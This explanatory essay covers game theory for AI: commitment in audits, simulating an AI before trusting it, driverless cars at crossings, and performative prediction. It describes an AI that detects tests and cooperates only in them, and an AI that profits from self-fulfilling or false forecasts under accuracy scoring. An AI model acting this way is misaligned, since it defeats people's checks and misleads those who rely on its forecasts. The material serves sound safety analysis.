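If the AI commits to an audit rule, it audits about as often as it did in the equilibrium, but the employee stops padding claims. Without commitment, the employee pads one claim in five, because the AI would have no reason to audit if the employee padded fewer. A committed AI audits even when it expects no padding, because the rule requires it to. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) proves this result for a general class of inspection problems, building on work by Michael Maschler from 1966. The inspector gains by committing to the equilibrium probability of inspection, while the other side obeys the law and does no worse than before.

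At an audit rate of exactly one in three, the employee is indifferent, so she could still pad. Von Stengel answers that the inspector could always raise the rate slightly. In practice, a wider margin costs little. Auditing 40% of claims costs the owner 4 per claim, and padding then loses the employee 10 on average. Even an employee who thought the rate was only 35% would still be honest.

Commitment also changes the effect of a larger penalty. If the employer doubles the loss from getting caught, to 200, the equilibrium without commitment still costs the owner 10 per claim. With a published rule, the AI can audit just over one in five claims, and the owner's cost falls to about 2 per claim.

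The leader can find the best commitment by working out the best strategy that would produce each possible response, then comparing the results. In the audit, honesty requires a rate of at least 1/3, with a minimum cost to the owner of 3.3, while padding requires a rate of at most 1/3, with a minimum cost of 36.7. The owner therefore commits to the rate that produces honesty at a cost of 3.3. Conitzer explains that computers can do this quickly even in large two-player games, whereas researchers at the time knew no comparably fast method for finding a Nash equilibrium. He cites systems that use such strategies for security at Los Angeles airport and for the US Coast Guard.

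The employee must know the rate but not which claims the AI will pick. If she can predict which ones it will audit, she pads only the others, and the 34% rule costs the owner 36.4 per claim. The AI then has to audit every claim, at a cost of 10, which is no better than the equilibrium. Conitzer draws the same distinction between committing to a mixed strategy and letting the follower see the action it produces. The best mixed commitment never leaves the leader worse off than a Nash equilibrium would, provided the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour or the leader can break them with a small adjustment. Committing to a single action can be disastrous. Holmes could have told Moriarty that he would ride to Dover with probability 0.4 and lost nothing, but if he had named his station, Moriarty would have killed him.

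A limited budget causes a further problem if the employee can see when it runs out. Suppose the AI can audit only one of her next two claims, she will know whether it has used that audit, and getting caught ends the game. If the AI audits the first claim with probability 1/4, padding that claim brings her 12.5 on average. If she gets away with it, the AI will certainly audit the second claim, so she files that one honestly. Being honest on the first claim also brings her 12.5 on average, because there is a 1/4 chance that the AI uses its audit and she can then safely gain 50 by padding the second. An audit rate slightly above 1/4 on the first claim therefore keeps her honest until the audit is used.

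Von Stengel shows that, for any number of periods and inspections, commitment leads the inspected side to obey while inspections remain and to break the rules whenever it can after the last one. Hiding the number of audits left would help the owner here. If the employee couldn't tell whether the AI had audited her first claim, the AI could choose at random which of the two claims to audit. Each claim would then have a 50% chance of being audited, and she would be honest on both.

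The employee would also benefit from committing first. If she could commit to padding just under one claim in five, the AI would do best to skip every audit, and she would gain almost 10 per claim instead of nothing. But as von Stengel points out, someone with a legal duty can't openly declare that she will break it, so only the owner can commit in this game.

### An AI that others can run in advance

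Publishing a rule is one way to make a strategy visible. Letting the other side run the AI beforehand is another. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* analyses games in which one player can pay to learn exactly what the other will do. In its main example, a client has $100,000 in savings and considers letting a company's AI manage the money. If the AI cooperates, it makes a profit of $50,000, which the client and the company share. If the company has instructed it to defect, it takes everything. The payoffs, in thousands of dollars, are:

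| | The AI cooperates | The AI defects |
|---|---|---|
| **The client trusts it** | client 25, company 25 | client −100, company 150 |
| **The client walks out** | client 0, company 0 | client 0, company 0 |

If the company expected the client to trust the AI, it would have the AI defect, so she walks out and both get nothing. The company then shares part of the AI's source code, and the client can pay 7 to have a programmer run the AI in a sandbox. If she pays, she trusts the AI only if it cooperates in the sandbox.

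This creates a new loop. If the client always ran the simulation, the company would always have the AI cooperate. She could then skip the simulation, save the 7, and trust the AI blindly, but then the company would have it defect. In the cooperative equilibrium, the AI defects 7% of the time, and the client simulates with probability 5/6 and otherwise trusts it blindly.

If she trusts the AI blindly, she gets 0.93 × 25 − 0.07 × 100 = 16.25 on average. If she simulates it first, she gets 0.93 × 25 − 7 = 16.25, because she avoids the loss but pays the fee. The company gets 25 if the AI cooperates. If the AI defects, the company gets 150 one time in six, which also averages 25. Both sides do better than when she walks out, but walking out is still an equilibrium, because checking isn't worth the fee if she expects the AI to defect most of the time.

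A lower fee doesn't make her simulate more often. Her rate has to leave the company indifferent between cooperating and defecting, so, as in the audit game, it depends on the company's payoffs and not on her fee. The fee changes how often the AI defects. With a fee of 1, the AI defects 1% of the time, she still simulates with probability 5/6, and her average gain rises to 23.75. In the trust game, cooperation lasts until the fee reaches 20, when her gain falls to zero.

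If someone paid the client to simulate the AI, she would do it every time. The company would then be a Stackelberg leader, because it would choose the AI's action knowing that she would see it and respond. Being open to inspection is therefore a kind of commitment, and it can benefit the inspected side. If the client has to pay a fee to simulate, the commitment is weaker, because the company never knows whether she has looked.

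Simulation can also harm both sides. In another of the paper's examples, one player proposes a joint business that would earn each of them 100. The second player would keep the profits in an account with a four-letter password. Without simulation, they work together safely, because the first player would have to guess the password from 456,976 possibilities to steal the money, and a wrong guess means prison. If the first player can easily simulate the second and learn the password, the second player foresees the theft and turns down the proposal, so neither earns the 100. In games where one side's gain is always the other's loss, only the simulating side can benefit.

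### An AI whose random choices nobody can foresee

The trust game assumes that a simulation reveals the AI's exact action. If the AI chooses using random numbers that the client can't predict, she learns only the probability of each action. In their 2024 sequel, Kovařík and colleagues found that the plain trust game then no longer has a cooperative equilibrium.

In their version, each side gains 20 if the client trusts the AI and it cooperates. If she trusts it and it defects, she loses 100 and the company gains 100. A simulation costs her 2. If the company planned to offer an AI that always cooperates, it could switch to one that cooperates 99% of the time, and a client who ran the simulation would still trust it. The company can keep lowering the rate to just above five times in six, where trusting is barely better for her than walking out. Her gain from trusting doesn't have to cover the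 2, because she has already spent it by the time she decides. A client who foresees all this won't pay for the simulation, so the AI defects and she walks out. The same failure occurs in any game where the AI sees her move before choosing its own.

Simulation helps again if the client can trust the AI partially. Suppose she can choose a safer arrangement in which each side gains 10 if the AI cooperates and she loses only 25 if it defects. Full trust is now better for her only if the AI cooperates at least 88% of the time. The company has a reason to keep the AI's cooperation rate at 88%, because when she simulates, a lower rate would cut the company's average gain from about 29 to about 12.

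In equilibrium, the company mostly offers the 88% AI and occasionally one that always defects. The client sometimes simulates and otherwise gives partial trust without checking. With a fee of 2, the company offers the defecting AI 8% of the time and the client simulates about 31% of the time. On average, the client gains about 3.4 and the company about 17. Kovařík and colleagues also prove that simulation can help when the two sides must both coordinate and trust each other. In the joint business example, unpredictable randomness removes the harm because the second player can generate a password that no simulation reveals.

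The published audit rate also depends on randomness that the employee can't foresee, even with a copy of the AI. That unpredictability protects the owner in the audit, but in the trust game it lets the company shortchange the client.

These results assume that the AI can't tell whether it is in a simulation, or can't act on the difference. Current language models often recognise that they are in a test, though not reliably, so the assumption holds only partly for them. An AI that could always tell would cooperate in every trial and defect afterwards. A client who paid 7 for the trial and trusted the result would lose 107 in total. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* acknowledges that the assumption may become harder to meet as agents grow more capable. It adds that a company might hand over fake source code, or change the code after sharing it.

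### Cars that always give way

The question of commitment arises on public roads when a driverless car and a pedestrian reach a crossing together. Whichever waits loses a few seconds, but if neither waits, they collide. Game theorists call this game Chicken. In one equilibrium the pedestrian goes and the car waits, in another the car goes and the pedestrian waits, and in the third both choose at random.

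When a car and a pedestrian both want to go first, the one that visibly commits to going gets to, because the other's best response is to wait. Being predictable could therefore help a car. But designers commonly program driverless cars to always yield to people, which also ends the loop, in the pedestrian's favour.

*Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) uses game theory to model how pedestrians interact with driverless cars. In the model, as UC Santa Cruz's *driving change* describes it, a pedestrian gives way to a human driver. She asserts her right to cross in front of a driverless car, and succeeds, because she knows that the car is never drunk or distracted and will obey the law. A UC Santa Cruz news release says that pedestrians could then act "with impunity", which might encourage neighbourhoods built around walking but also slow the adoption of driverless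 cars. In a 2016 blog post, *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, Millard-Ball imagined Manhattan and San Francisco gridlocked in 2050.

The argument works only if pedestrians know which cars are driverless. Millard-Ball acknowledged that this may not be obvious while driverless and human-driven cars share the road, and that people may wait until they are sure a car has seen them, according to The Drive's *pedestrians could bully self driving cars into traffic jam hell*.

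Evidence on whether people behave this way is mixed. *Wait or cross?* (2026) summarises an Australian survey in which 493 people reported a stronger intention to cross in risky situations, and saw less risk in doing so, when the vehicle was automated rather than human-driven. But the survey measured intentions rather than behaviour. *Modeling Vehicle-Type-Specific Pedestrian Crash Avoidance Behavior in Safety-Critical Interactions* (2026) found that, in near-collisions generated by a machine-learning model, pedestrians gave way to automated vehicles more often than to human-driven ones. The paper suggests that people may be wary because they don't know how the vehicles make decisions. If so, the caution could fade as people get used to the vehicles, and Millard-Ball's prediction would apply later.

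Other drivers also seem to take advantage of the cars' caution. In interviews for *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026), passengers described the cars as overly cautious. One said the car "keeps letting others go", and the study reports that this style made the cars vulnerable to being cut off.

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, has moved away from extreme caution and has been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive", according to *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025). Chris Ludwick, a product director there, said that this was necessary to expand in San Francisco and that cars that are too passive become disruptive. He did not say that pedestrians were exploiting the cars, so the change is consistent with Millard-Ball's argument but does not confirm it.

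A pedestrian told Bindley that a Waymo began to accelerate as soon as he had walked past the front of it, and he concluded that the company had made the programming more aggressive. People who revise their predictions like this may be less willing to step out, but nobody seems to have measured the effect. Waymo's safety record is also disputed. The company reports 91% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) describes a CNN investigation that found close calls with pedestrians and cyclists and disruption to emergency services.

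Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, tested a car that doesn't always yield. Such a car is meant to solve what engineers call the *freezing robot problem*, in which people learn to push in front of a machine that stops for everyone, so it may never get anywhere. Their solution divides the approach to a crossing into a series of short games. In each, the car and the pedestrian choose to go slow or fast, and slowing down lets the other pass first. The chance of yielding rises as they get closer but never reaches certainty. The small remaining chance that the car will keep going gives the pedestrian a reason to yield sometimes.

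In the experiment, 27 people each made 20 crossings in front of a real vehicle with a safety operator on board. The pedestrians won 57% of the contested encounters and the car won 43%. Their chance of having yielded rose from about zero at four metres to almost one near the crossing point, much as the model predicts. The model fitted best when a collision counted as no worse than a three-second delay, which can't be how people value being hit by a car in traffic. The vehicle moved at only 0.2 metres per second, so the pedestrians had to take small steps to match its speed, and they knew the operator could stop it. Soni and Fox suggest that the three seconds may partly reflect the discomfort of having the vehicle come too close, in which case a car could deter people without real danger of hitting them.

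The operator made three emergency stops. Each time, the pedestrian said afterwards that they had been deliberately testing the operator and would have been less aggressive without the operator's protection. They pushed ahead because they were confident that something would stop the car, which is a small demonstration of Millard-Ball's argument. The experiment did not include a car that always yields, so it can't show how much the uncertainty helped.

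### When nobody can commit

The leader can commit only if it has a credible way to bind itself. The owner in the audit would save money by announcing the 34% rule and then quietly skipping the audits, and a software update could change the AI's behaviour overnight. Von Stengel imagines a "roulette wheel" whose odds the inspected side can verify. An employer could get a similar effect by selecting claims with public lottery numbers drawn after the filing deadline, since anyone could check the numbers but not predict them. A carmaker has a harder problem, because it could hardly publish a policy of sometimes not stopping for people.

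A commitment also has no effect if the other side doesn't observe it. An employee who files ten claims a year would expect three or four audits under the 34% rule and two if the real rate were 20%. She could hardly tell from her own claims which rate applied, so the employer would have to publish audit figures for the whole staff.

A commitment is weaker if checking it takes even a little money or effort. A client who is certain that a company has kept its word has no reason to check, and the company then has less reason to keep its word. Kovařík and colleagues point out that paying her to check may not solve this, because she could take the money and check carelessly.

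Finally, both sides may try to commit first. If the owner commits to auditing one claim in three while the employee somehow commits to padding one in five, neither can respond to the other. On average, the owner loses 10 per claim and the employee gains nothing, as in the equilibrium without commitment. In Chicken, two drivers who both commit to going straight will crash. If each side is a program that simulates the other before it commits, neither may ever finish.

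## Can an AI publish a prediction that stays true after people react to it?

An AI's owner can make sure its published audit rate is true, because the rate describes what the AI itself will do. But a published forecast of traffic, prices or votes describes what other people will do, and they may change their plans when they read it. The forecaster then has to find a forecast that already allows for their reaction.

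Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, give two examples from hospitals. If a model forecasts that a patient will soon be readmitted, staff may arrange extra care that prevents it. This forecast is *self-defeating*, because acting on it makes the event less likely. If a model forecasts that a patient will die, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient dies. This forecast is *self-fulfilling*, because acting on it makes the death more likely.

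Morgenstern doubted public forecasts of the economy because people react to them. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) summarises his 1928 argument that a forecast with enough authority and reach causes economic activity that changes the outcome. Correcting the forecast doesn't seem to help, because people then react to the corrected version. The philosopher Roger Buck later gave the example of an economist who predicts a glut of wheat and a fall in its price. Growers who believe the forecast plant something else, so there is no glut, and the price may even rise.

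### Why a correct forecast can exist

Two replies to Morgenstern appeared in 1954. Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, considered price forecasts. Herbert Simon considered election forecasts, which can draw voters towards the leading candidate (a bandwagon effect) or the trailing one (an underdog effect). All three argued that a forecaster who knows how people react to forecasts can look for one that will be correct after they react.

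The proof is the fixed-point argument from the section on equilibria. Let *R*(*x*) be the outcome after people react to a forecast *x*, with both between 0 and 1. If *R* is continuous, so that a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump, then by the intermediate value theorem at least one forecast satisfies *R*(*x*) = *x* and is therefore correct.

The same proof works for any quantity with a lowest and a highest possible value, but it doesn't show that there is only one correct forecast. Suppose a bank publishes a forecast *x* of the share of customers who will withdraw their savings this week, and the share who then withdraw is 3*x*² − 2*x*³. Forecasts of 0, 50% and 100% are all correct, so the bank's choice among them determines whether none, half or all of its customers withdraw.

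In *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, Palacio-Vera (2023) distinguishes "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, as in a bank run, from "hermits", who do the opposite, as when drivers avoid a road they expect to be busy. In his model, if everyone is a tracker and believes a public forecast, announcing it can make it come true, even when the forecaster could not have made a correct forecast that nobody else saw.

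### Finding the forecast for a busy road

Suppose an AI publishes a forecast that a share *p* of drivers will take the coast road tomorrow, and the share who actually take it is 0.9 − 0.8*p*. The higher the forecast, the more drivers choose another route. The forecast is correct if *p* = 0.9 − 0.8*p*, which gives *p* = 0.5.

An AI that didn't know this formula could publish each day's result as the next day's forecast. If it starts with 0.9, 18% of drivers take the road. It then forecasts 0.18, and 75.6% take it. Each forecast is on the opposite side of 0.5 from the last but 20% closer to it. The 17th forecast after the first is less than one percentage point from 0.5.

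On the valley road, drivers react more strongly, and the share that takes it is 1.1 − 1.2*p*. The correct forecast is again 0.5, but each new forecast is 20% further from 0.5 than the last. A share can't go below 0 or above 1, so the forecasts end up alternating between 0, where nobody takes the road, and 1, where everybody does.

Averaging each result with the forecast that led to it solves this problem. After a forecast of *p*, the next forecast is (*p* + 1.1 − 1.2*p*)/2, or 0.55 − 0.1*p*, and the error shrinks by 90% each time.

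| Forecast | Coast road | Valley road | Valley road with averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 2nd | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| 3rd | 0.756 | 0.644 | 0.501 |
| 4th | 0.295 | 0.327 | 0.4999 |
| 5th | 0.664 | 0.707 | 0.50001 |

Averaging works here because drivers overreact in the opposite direction to the forecast. It would not keep the bank's forecast near 50%, because if the bank forecasts 60%, 64.8% of customers withdraw their savings. Averaging would only slow the drift towards 100%.

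The valley road also shows why a correct forecast doesn't depend on successive forecasts converging. Buck had assumed that it did, which Grunberg and Modigliani (1965), in *Reflexive Prediction*, called an "admittedly tempting mistake". In their theorem, the forecaster solves for the correct forecast before publishing anything, rather than reaching it through a series of wrong ones.

To do that, the forecaster has to know *R*, which Palacio-Vera considers a demanding requirement because *R* depends on how many people believe the forecast. Suppose half of the drivers ignore forecasts, and 70% of that half take the coast road whatever the AI publishes. The overall share taking the road is then 0.8 − 0.4*p*. If the AI still publishes 0.5, 60% of drivers will take the road, and the correct forecast is now about 0.57. Averaging would find it without a formula, but only after publishing some wrong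 forecasts, and only if drivers keep reacting in the same way.

Even a forecaster with full knowledge may be unable to publish a correct prediction. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) studied a model of a whole economy under uncertainty. He found that even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

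### When the forecast comes from a trained model

Owners often retrain AI models on recent data, much as the coast road AI reused each day's result. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, worked out what happens when the model has influenced those data. A *performative prediction* is one that changes the probability of what it predicts. Their main tool is the *distribution map*, which gives, for each possible model, the data that would result from using it. For the coast road, the map pairs a forecast of *p* with a share of 0.9 − 0.8*p*. For a bank, it would pair each credit model with the applications and defaults that follow when the bank uses that model to set interest rates.

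A model is *performatively stable* if it fits the data it causes at least as well as any other model would. Retraining it on that data gives the same model back, so it is a fixed point of retraining. A model is *performatively optimal* if its error on the data it causes is no higher than any other model's error on the data that other model would cause.

The forecast that stays true after people react can differ from the one with the lowest average error. In a simplified version of an example from Perdomo and colleagues, a bank charges customers more if its model forecasts a higher chance of default, and the extra cost makes default more likely. For one risky group, a forecast of *f* leads to an actual chance of 0.6 + 0.2*f*. The stable forecast is 0.75, which matches the actual default rate once the bank has acted on it. But a forecast of 0.83 has a slightly lower average squared error (0.183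 against 0.188), even though only 77% of these customers then default. The exaggerated forecast leads to more defaults, which makes the group's outcomes easier to predict.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this *steering*, and use *learning* to mean fitting the data as they are. The designer of an optimal model is like a Stackelberg leader, allowing for people's reaction before committing to the model. Whether an AI has reason to steer depends on what its designer rewards, which the next section covers.

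Three quantities determine whether repeated retraining is sure to reach a stable model:

- *ε* is the most the data can shift when the model's parameters change by one unit.
- *β* is the most the slope of the loss (the penalty for errors) can change when the data shift by one unit.
- *γ* is the least the slope of the loss changes when the parameters move by one unit, so it measures how sharply the loss curves around the best model.

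If the parameters change by *δ*, the data shift by at most *εδ*, which changes the slope of the loss by at most *βεδ*. The slope is zero at the best model for the new data. Because the slope changes by at least *γ* per unit change in the parameters, that model is at most *βεδ*/*γ* from the old best one. Each round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most *ρ* = *εβ*/*γ*. If *ρ* is below 1, there is exactly one stable model and retraining converges to it. With half the squared error as the loss, *β* and *γ* are both 1 for the two roads, so *ρ* is 0.8 for the coast road and 1.2 for the valley road.

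Weak reactions don't guarantee that retraining will settle if the loss doesn't curve. Suppose a model has one parameter *θ* between −1 and 1, the loss is *θ* times the outcome, and using the model makes the outcome 0.01*θ*. When the outcome is positive, the best *θ* is −1. That makes the outcome negative, so the best *θ* becomes 1. Retraining then jumps between −1 and 1 forever, even though the outcome hardly reacts to the model. If the loss curves and reactions are weak, every stable model is also close to every optimal one.

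### Reactions that jump

People often act on a forecast only when it crosses a threshold, which makes *R* discontinuous. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) describes public schools in Wisconsin that give extra help to students whose forecast chance of graduating is below a cutoff. The actual chance of graduating jumps at the cutoff because only students below it get the help.

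The expense audit has a jump too. Suppose the AI publishes its forecast of the probability that the employee will pad a claim, and audits the claim if the forecast is 0.2 or more. She then pads only if the forecast is below 0.2, so no single forecast can be correct. In the equilibrium without a published forecast, the AI avoids the jump by randomising the audit.

The AI could instead randomise the forecast, publishing 0.2 for four claims in five and 0.199 for the rest. She would pad only the claims with a forecast of 0.199, which are 20% of the total, and the average forecast would be 0.1998. The forecasts would therefore match her behaviour very closely on average, although each would be badly wrong about its own claim.

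In his 2025 paper, Perdomo proved that an AI can efficiently find randomised forecasts that are calibrated in roughly this sense, however people react. The theorem assumes that outcomes have a lowest and a highest possible value, and that the forecast changes only the outcome and not the information the AI bases it on. The second assumption fits a forecast of heart disease based on age and past smoking, but not one based on answers that patients can adjust.

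The theorem is about forecasts that must pass a set of tests. Each test gives every forecast a weight, which can depend on the forecast itself and on what the AI knows about the person. The forecasts pass a test if the weighted average of outcome minus forecast is close to zero. If everyone gets equal weight, the test checks only that the average forecast matches the average outcome, which is all that Simon, Grunberg and Modigliani asked for. A test that gives weight only to drivers over 60 checks the averages for that group. The AI can pass any finite collection of tests whose weights vary continuously with the forecast, including weights that decision trees or neural networks compute from a person's details.

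An existing algorithm called K29 can do this. Before each forecast, the AI adds up its past errors for every possible value *p*, giving more weight to errors from similar cases with forecasts near *p*. The total, *S*(*p*), is positive if such forecasts have tended to be too low and negative if they have tended to be too high. The AI publishes a value at which *S*(*p*) is zero, so no outcome can add to an error that has already built up. If *S* doesn't cross zero, it publishes 0 or 1, whichever can only reduce the error. This works for any sequence of outcomes, including outcomes people choose after seeing the forecast. After many rounds, the AI makes each new forecast with a rule picked at random from those it has used so far.

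The error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds. With ten tests and 100,000 rounds, Perdomo's bound gives an error of at most about 0.043 on every test, with 99% probability.

K29 relies on the intermediate value theorem, as the 1954 argument did, but applies it to *S*, which the AI constructs itself. *S* is continuous because the tests are, even if people's reactions are not. Because K29 relies on continuous tests, a test with a sharp cutoff can still reveal errors in the forecasts. In the audit, anyone who sorted the claims by their exact forecast would find that she padded every claim marked 0.199 and none marked 0.2.

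Perdomo also warns that forecasts can pass all the continuous tests and still explain none of the variation in outcomes. In his example, the chance of an event is 0.01 above the forecast if the forecast is 0.5 or less, and 0.01 below it otherwise. An AI that chooses at random between 0.5 and a number very slightly higher passes every such test. But these calibrated forecasts make the event happen about half the time, and their average squared error is 0.25, the highest possible here. If the AI always forecast 0, the event would happen only 1% of the time and the error would be 0.01.

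Calibration also costs the owner money in the audit. The AI audits four claims in five, for which the owner pays 10 each, and the owner loses 50 on the fifth, so the average loss is 18 per claim. That is worse than the 10 per claim in equilibrium, when the AI publishes nothing, and much worse than the 3.4 per claim with the published 34% audit rate. The employee gains 10 per claim on average, because she can use the forecast to see when it is safe to pad.

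### Can people make every forecast wrong?

Harel (2026), in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, argues that self-defeating reactions make prediction impossible in some cases. He accepts the logic of the 1954 theorem but thinks its assumptions often fail. The theorem assumes that the outcome has a lowest and a highest value, that the reaction varies continuously with the forecast, and that the forecaster can specify the reaction at all.

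Harel calls a reaction *weak* if the forecaster can predict it and nobody is trying to prove the forecast wrong. A weak reaction can still be discontinuous. In a town with ten voters, a candidate's share can only be 0%, 10%, 20% and so on. Shoppers may treat $39.99 and $40 very differently, so demand changes abruptly at $40. A correct forecast may not exist when reactions are discontinuous, so the forecaster has to check each case.

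The election example seems less damaging than the price example. If raising the forecast by one vote never changes the result by more than one vote, then by the same argument as before, some forecast must be either right or off by one vote. An error of one vote hardly matters in a large electorate unless the result is extremely close. Thresholds like the $40 price can cause much larger errors.

A *strong* reaction is one that nobody could have predicted, because people invent something new. Harel imagines a physicist who correctly calculates that an asteroid will hit the Earth in 100 days and that no existing technology can stop it. An engineer reads this and invents a way to stop it. Harel acknowledges that inventions are unpredictable anyway, but argues that a forecast can prompt one that would not otherwise have happened. He also gives a real case in which a forecast failed because people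 acted on it. Some decades ago, many scientists expected the snow leopard to die out soon. Governments and other organisations responded with conservation work, and in 2017 the International Union for Conservation of Nature stopped classing it as endangered.

A *vicious* reaction is one that aims to make the forecast false. Grunberg and Modigliani conceded that no correct public forecast is possible in that case, which they compared to a game of matching coins where one player has to show her coin first, but they doubted that it mattered in practice. Harel suggests that it might, since companies facing a price cap could deliberately produce less than the government's economist predicted, so that the cap looks too low and the government raises it. He admits that this would be hard to verify because the companies would hide it. A later section covers people who always do the opposite of what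 an AI predicts.

Harel's argument and Perdomo's theorem are compatible because they define a correct forecast differently. Harel assumes that the forecaster states one value, which must come true on that occasion. Perdomo allows random forecasts and requires only that their errors cancel out over many cases, under tests that treat nearly equal forecasts alike. Jumps in the response to a forecast, or an employee who pads exactly when the forecast is low, can therefore rule out a correct forecast under Harel's definition but not under Perdomo's.

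The right standard depends on what people use the forecast for. A traffic service that publishes thousands of forecasts can reasonably aim for errors that cancel out. Someone deciding whether to evacuate a city before an asteroid strike can't rely on that, because there is only one strike to average over. Even for traffic, calibration is a low standard if the forecasts are never more useful than "about half".

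### How hard it is to find a stable model

The AI can also use the intermediate value theorem to find a correct forecast quickly. Suppose it predicts that 60% of drivers will take the valley road, and 38% do. That is fewer than predicted, so a correct forecast lies between 0% and 60%. The AI then tries the midpoint, 30%, and 74% take the road, so a correct forecast lies between 30% and 60%. Each new forecast halves the interval, and ten of them narrow it to less than 0.1 percentage points, however strongly drivers react.

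This no longer works for a model with many parameters, because a result that is too high or too low doesn't show which parameters to change. Retraining still finds the stable model when *ρ* is below 1. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) shows that once *ρ* is even slightly above 1, finding an approximately stable model is PPAD-complete. That makes it as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, so a fast method probably doesn't exist. The result holds even if the loss is a squared error and the data shift in proportion to the model's parameters, as they do for the two roads. It concerns the hardest cases, so a particular model with *ρ* above 1 may still be easy to stabilise.

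Farina and Perdomo avoid this difficulty by letting the AI choose at random among several models. Their method uses any *no-regret* algorithm, meaning one whose average loss ends up no worse than that of the best single model in hindsight. The AI deploys each model the algorithm produces in turn, then picks among them at random for each new prediction. This mixture is stable almost by definition, because "no regret" and "stable" both mean that no single model would have done better on the data these models caused. The proof makes no assumption about how people react.

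Suppose the outcome is 1 if the forecast is 0.5 or less, and 0 if it is higher. With ordinary retraining, an AI learns only from the latest outcome, so its forecasts alternate between 0 and 1 and are always wrong by 1. If it instead forecasts the average of all outcomes so far, its forecasts run 0, 1, 0.5, 0.67, 0.5, 0.6, 0.5, 0.57 and so on, settling around 0.5. These forecasts are still wrong by about a half every time, but unlike those from ordinary retraining, they have no regret, meaning that no single fixed forecast would have done better on the same outcomes.

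The drawback is that the AI has to try out many models on real people. A large platform might collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but release a new model only a few dozen times a year. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, reduce the number of releases to roughly *d* log(1/*e*), where *d* is the number of parameters and *e* is the error that the owner will accept. Making the error ten times smaller adds a fixed number of releases, whereas the earlier method multiplies them. The new method repeatedly rules out part of the space of possible models, as the AI on the valley road did by halving the interval. They show that when the accepted error is small, no method can do much better in the worst case. But modern AI models can have a very large *d*, and one with a million parameters could still need millions of releases.

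Choosing a model at random also means that two people with identical records can get different forecasts, which a bank or a school might find hard to justify. If *ρ* is 1 or less, the owner can avoid this by averaging the parameters of all the models in the mixture, which gives a single stable model. If *ρ* is above 1, the averaged model isn't guaranteed to be stable, so the owner may have to keep choosing at random.

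## Which prediction does an AI have an incentive to make?

*The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, a 2019 short story by the AI safety researcher Abram Demski, is about a machine whose only task is to predict the future accurately. Self-fulfilling predictions make such a machine look more accurate, so rewarding it only for accuracy may favour them, whether or not they benefit anyone.

A correct public forecast often exists, but training may not lead an AI to it. Under the definition in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020), a learner has an *incentive* to do something if doing it can improve its performance, so an AI can have an incentive without wanting anything.

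The usual way to reward accuracy is a *proper scoring rule*, which gives a forecaster its best expected score when it reports the probability it believes. The best-known example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. It is a penalty, so lower is better. A forecaster that always says 50% scores 0.25, as *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) notes. If the forecast is *p* and the true probability is *q*, the expected penalty is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The first term is the forecast's error, and the second is how unpredictable the event is. If the forecast has no effect on the event, the AI can reduce only the error, so honesty is best. If people react to the forecast, the AI can also reduce its penalty by making the event more predictable.

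### When the best-scoring forecast is false

Suppose an AI publishes the probability that a town's petrol stations will run dry this weekend, and people who read a high forecast fill up early. Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.9 might both be correct after people react. Under squared-error scoring, the expected penalty is 0.25 for the forecast of 0.5 and 0.09 for 0.9, so the AI scores better with the forecast that makes a shortage more likely.

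The best-scoring forecast may not even be correct, as with the bank's exaggerated forecasts of default. Suppose people react less strongly, so that a forecast of *p* makes the probability of a shortage 0.2 + 0.5*p*. The only correct forecast is then 0.4, but a forecast of 0 scores better.

| Forecast | Actual probability | Penalty for error | Penalty for unpredictability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
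| 0 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.28 |

The expense audit has the same problem if the AI publishes its forecasts. A forecast of 0.2 is the lowest that triggers an audit, which keeps the employee honest, and its penalty of 0.04 is the smallest the AI can get. An AI rewarded only for accuracy would therefore forecast 0.2 for every claim and audit them all, at a cost of 10 each, without finding any padding.

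*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers react to the forecast, which changes the chance of a run, and forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each match the resulting chance. But under the Brier score the best forecast is 100%, even though it makes a run only 94.6% likely. Its expected penalty is 0.054, while any forecast below 60% has an expected penalty of at least about 0.078.

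They also proved that such cases are normal. For any strictly proper scoring rule (one where every dishonest report scores worse if forecasts have no influence), people can react in a way that leaves only one correct forecast but makes a false one score better. If the reaction is a smooth function drawn at random, then under fairly mild conditions the best-scoring forecast is almost never a correct forecast between 0 and 1. With the Brier score, which squares the error, a small move away from a correct forecast adds very little error but changes the event's unpredictability roughly in proportion to the move. So a correct forecast can be the best one only if it is exactly 0.5 or if small changes in it have no effect on people.

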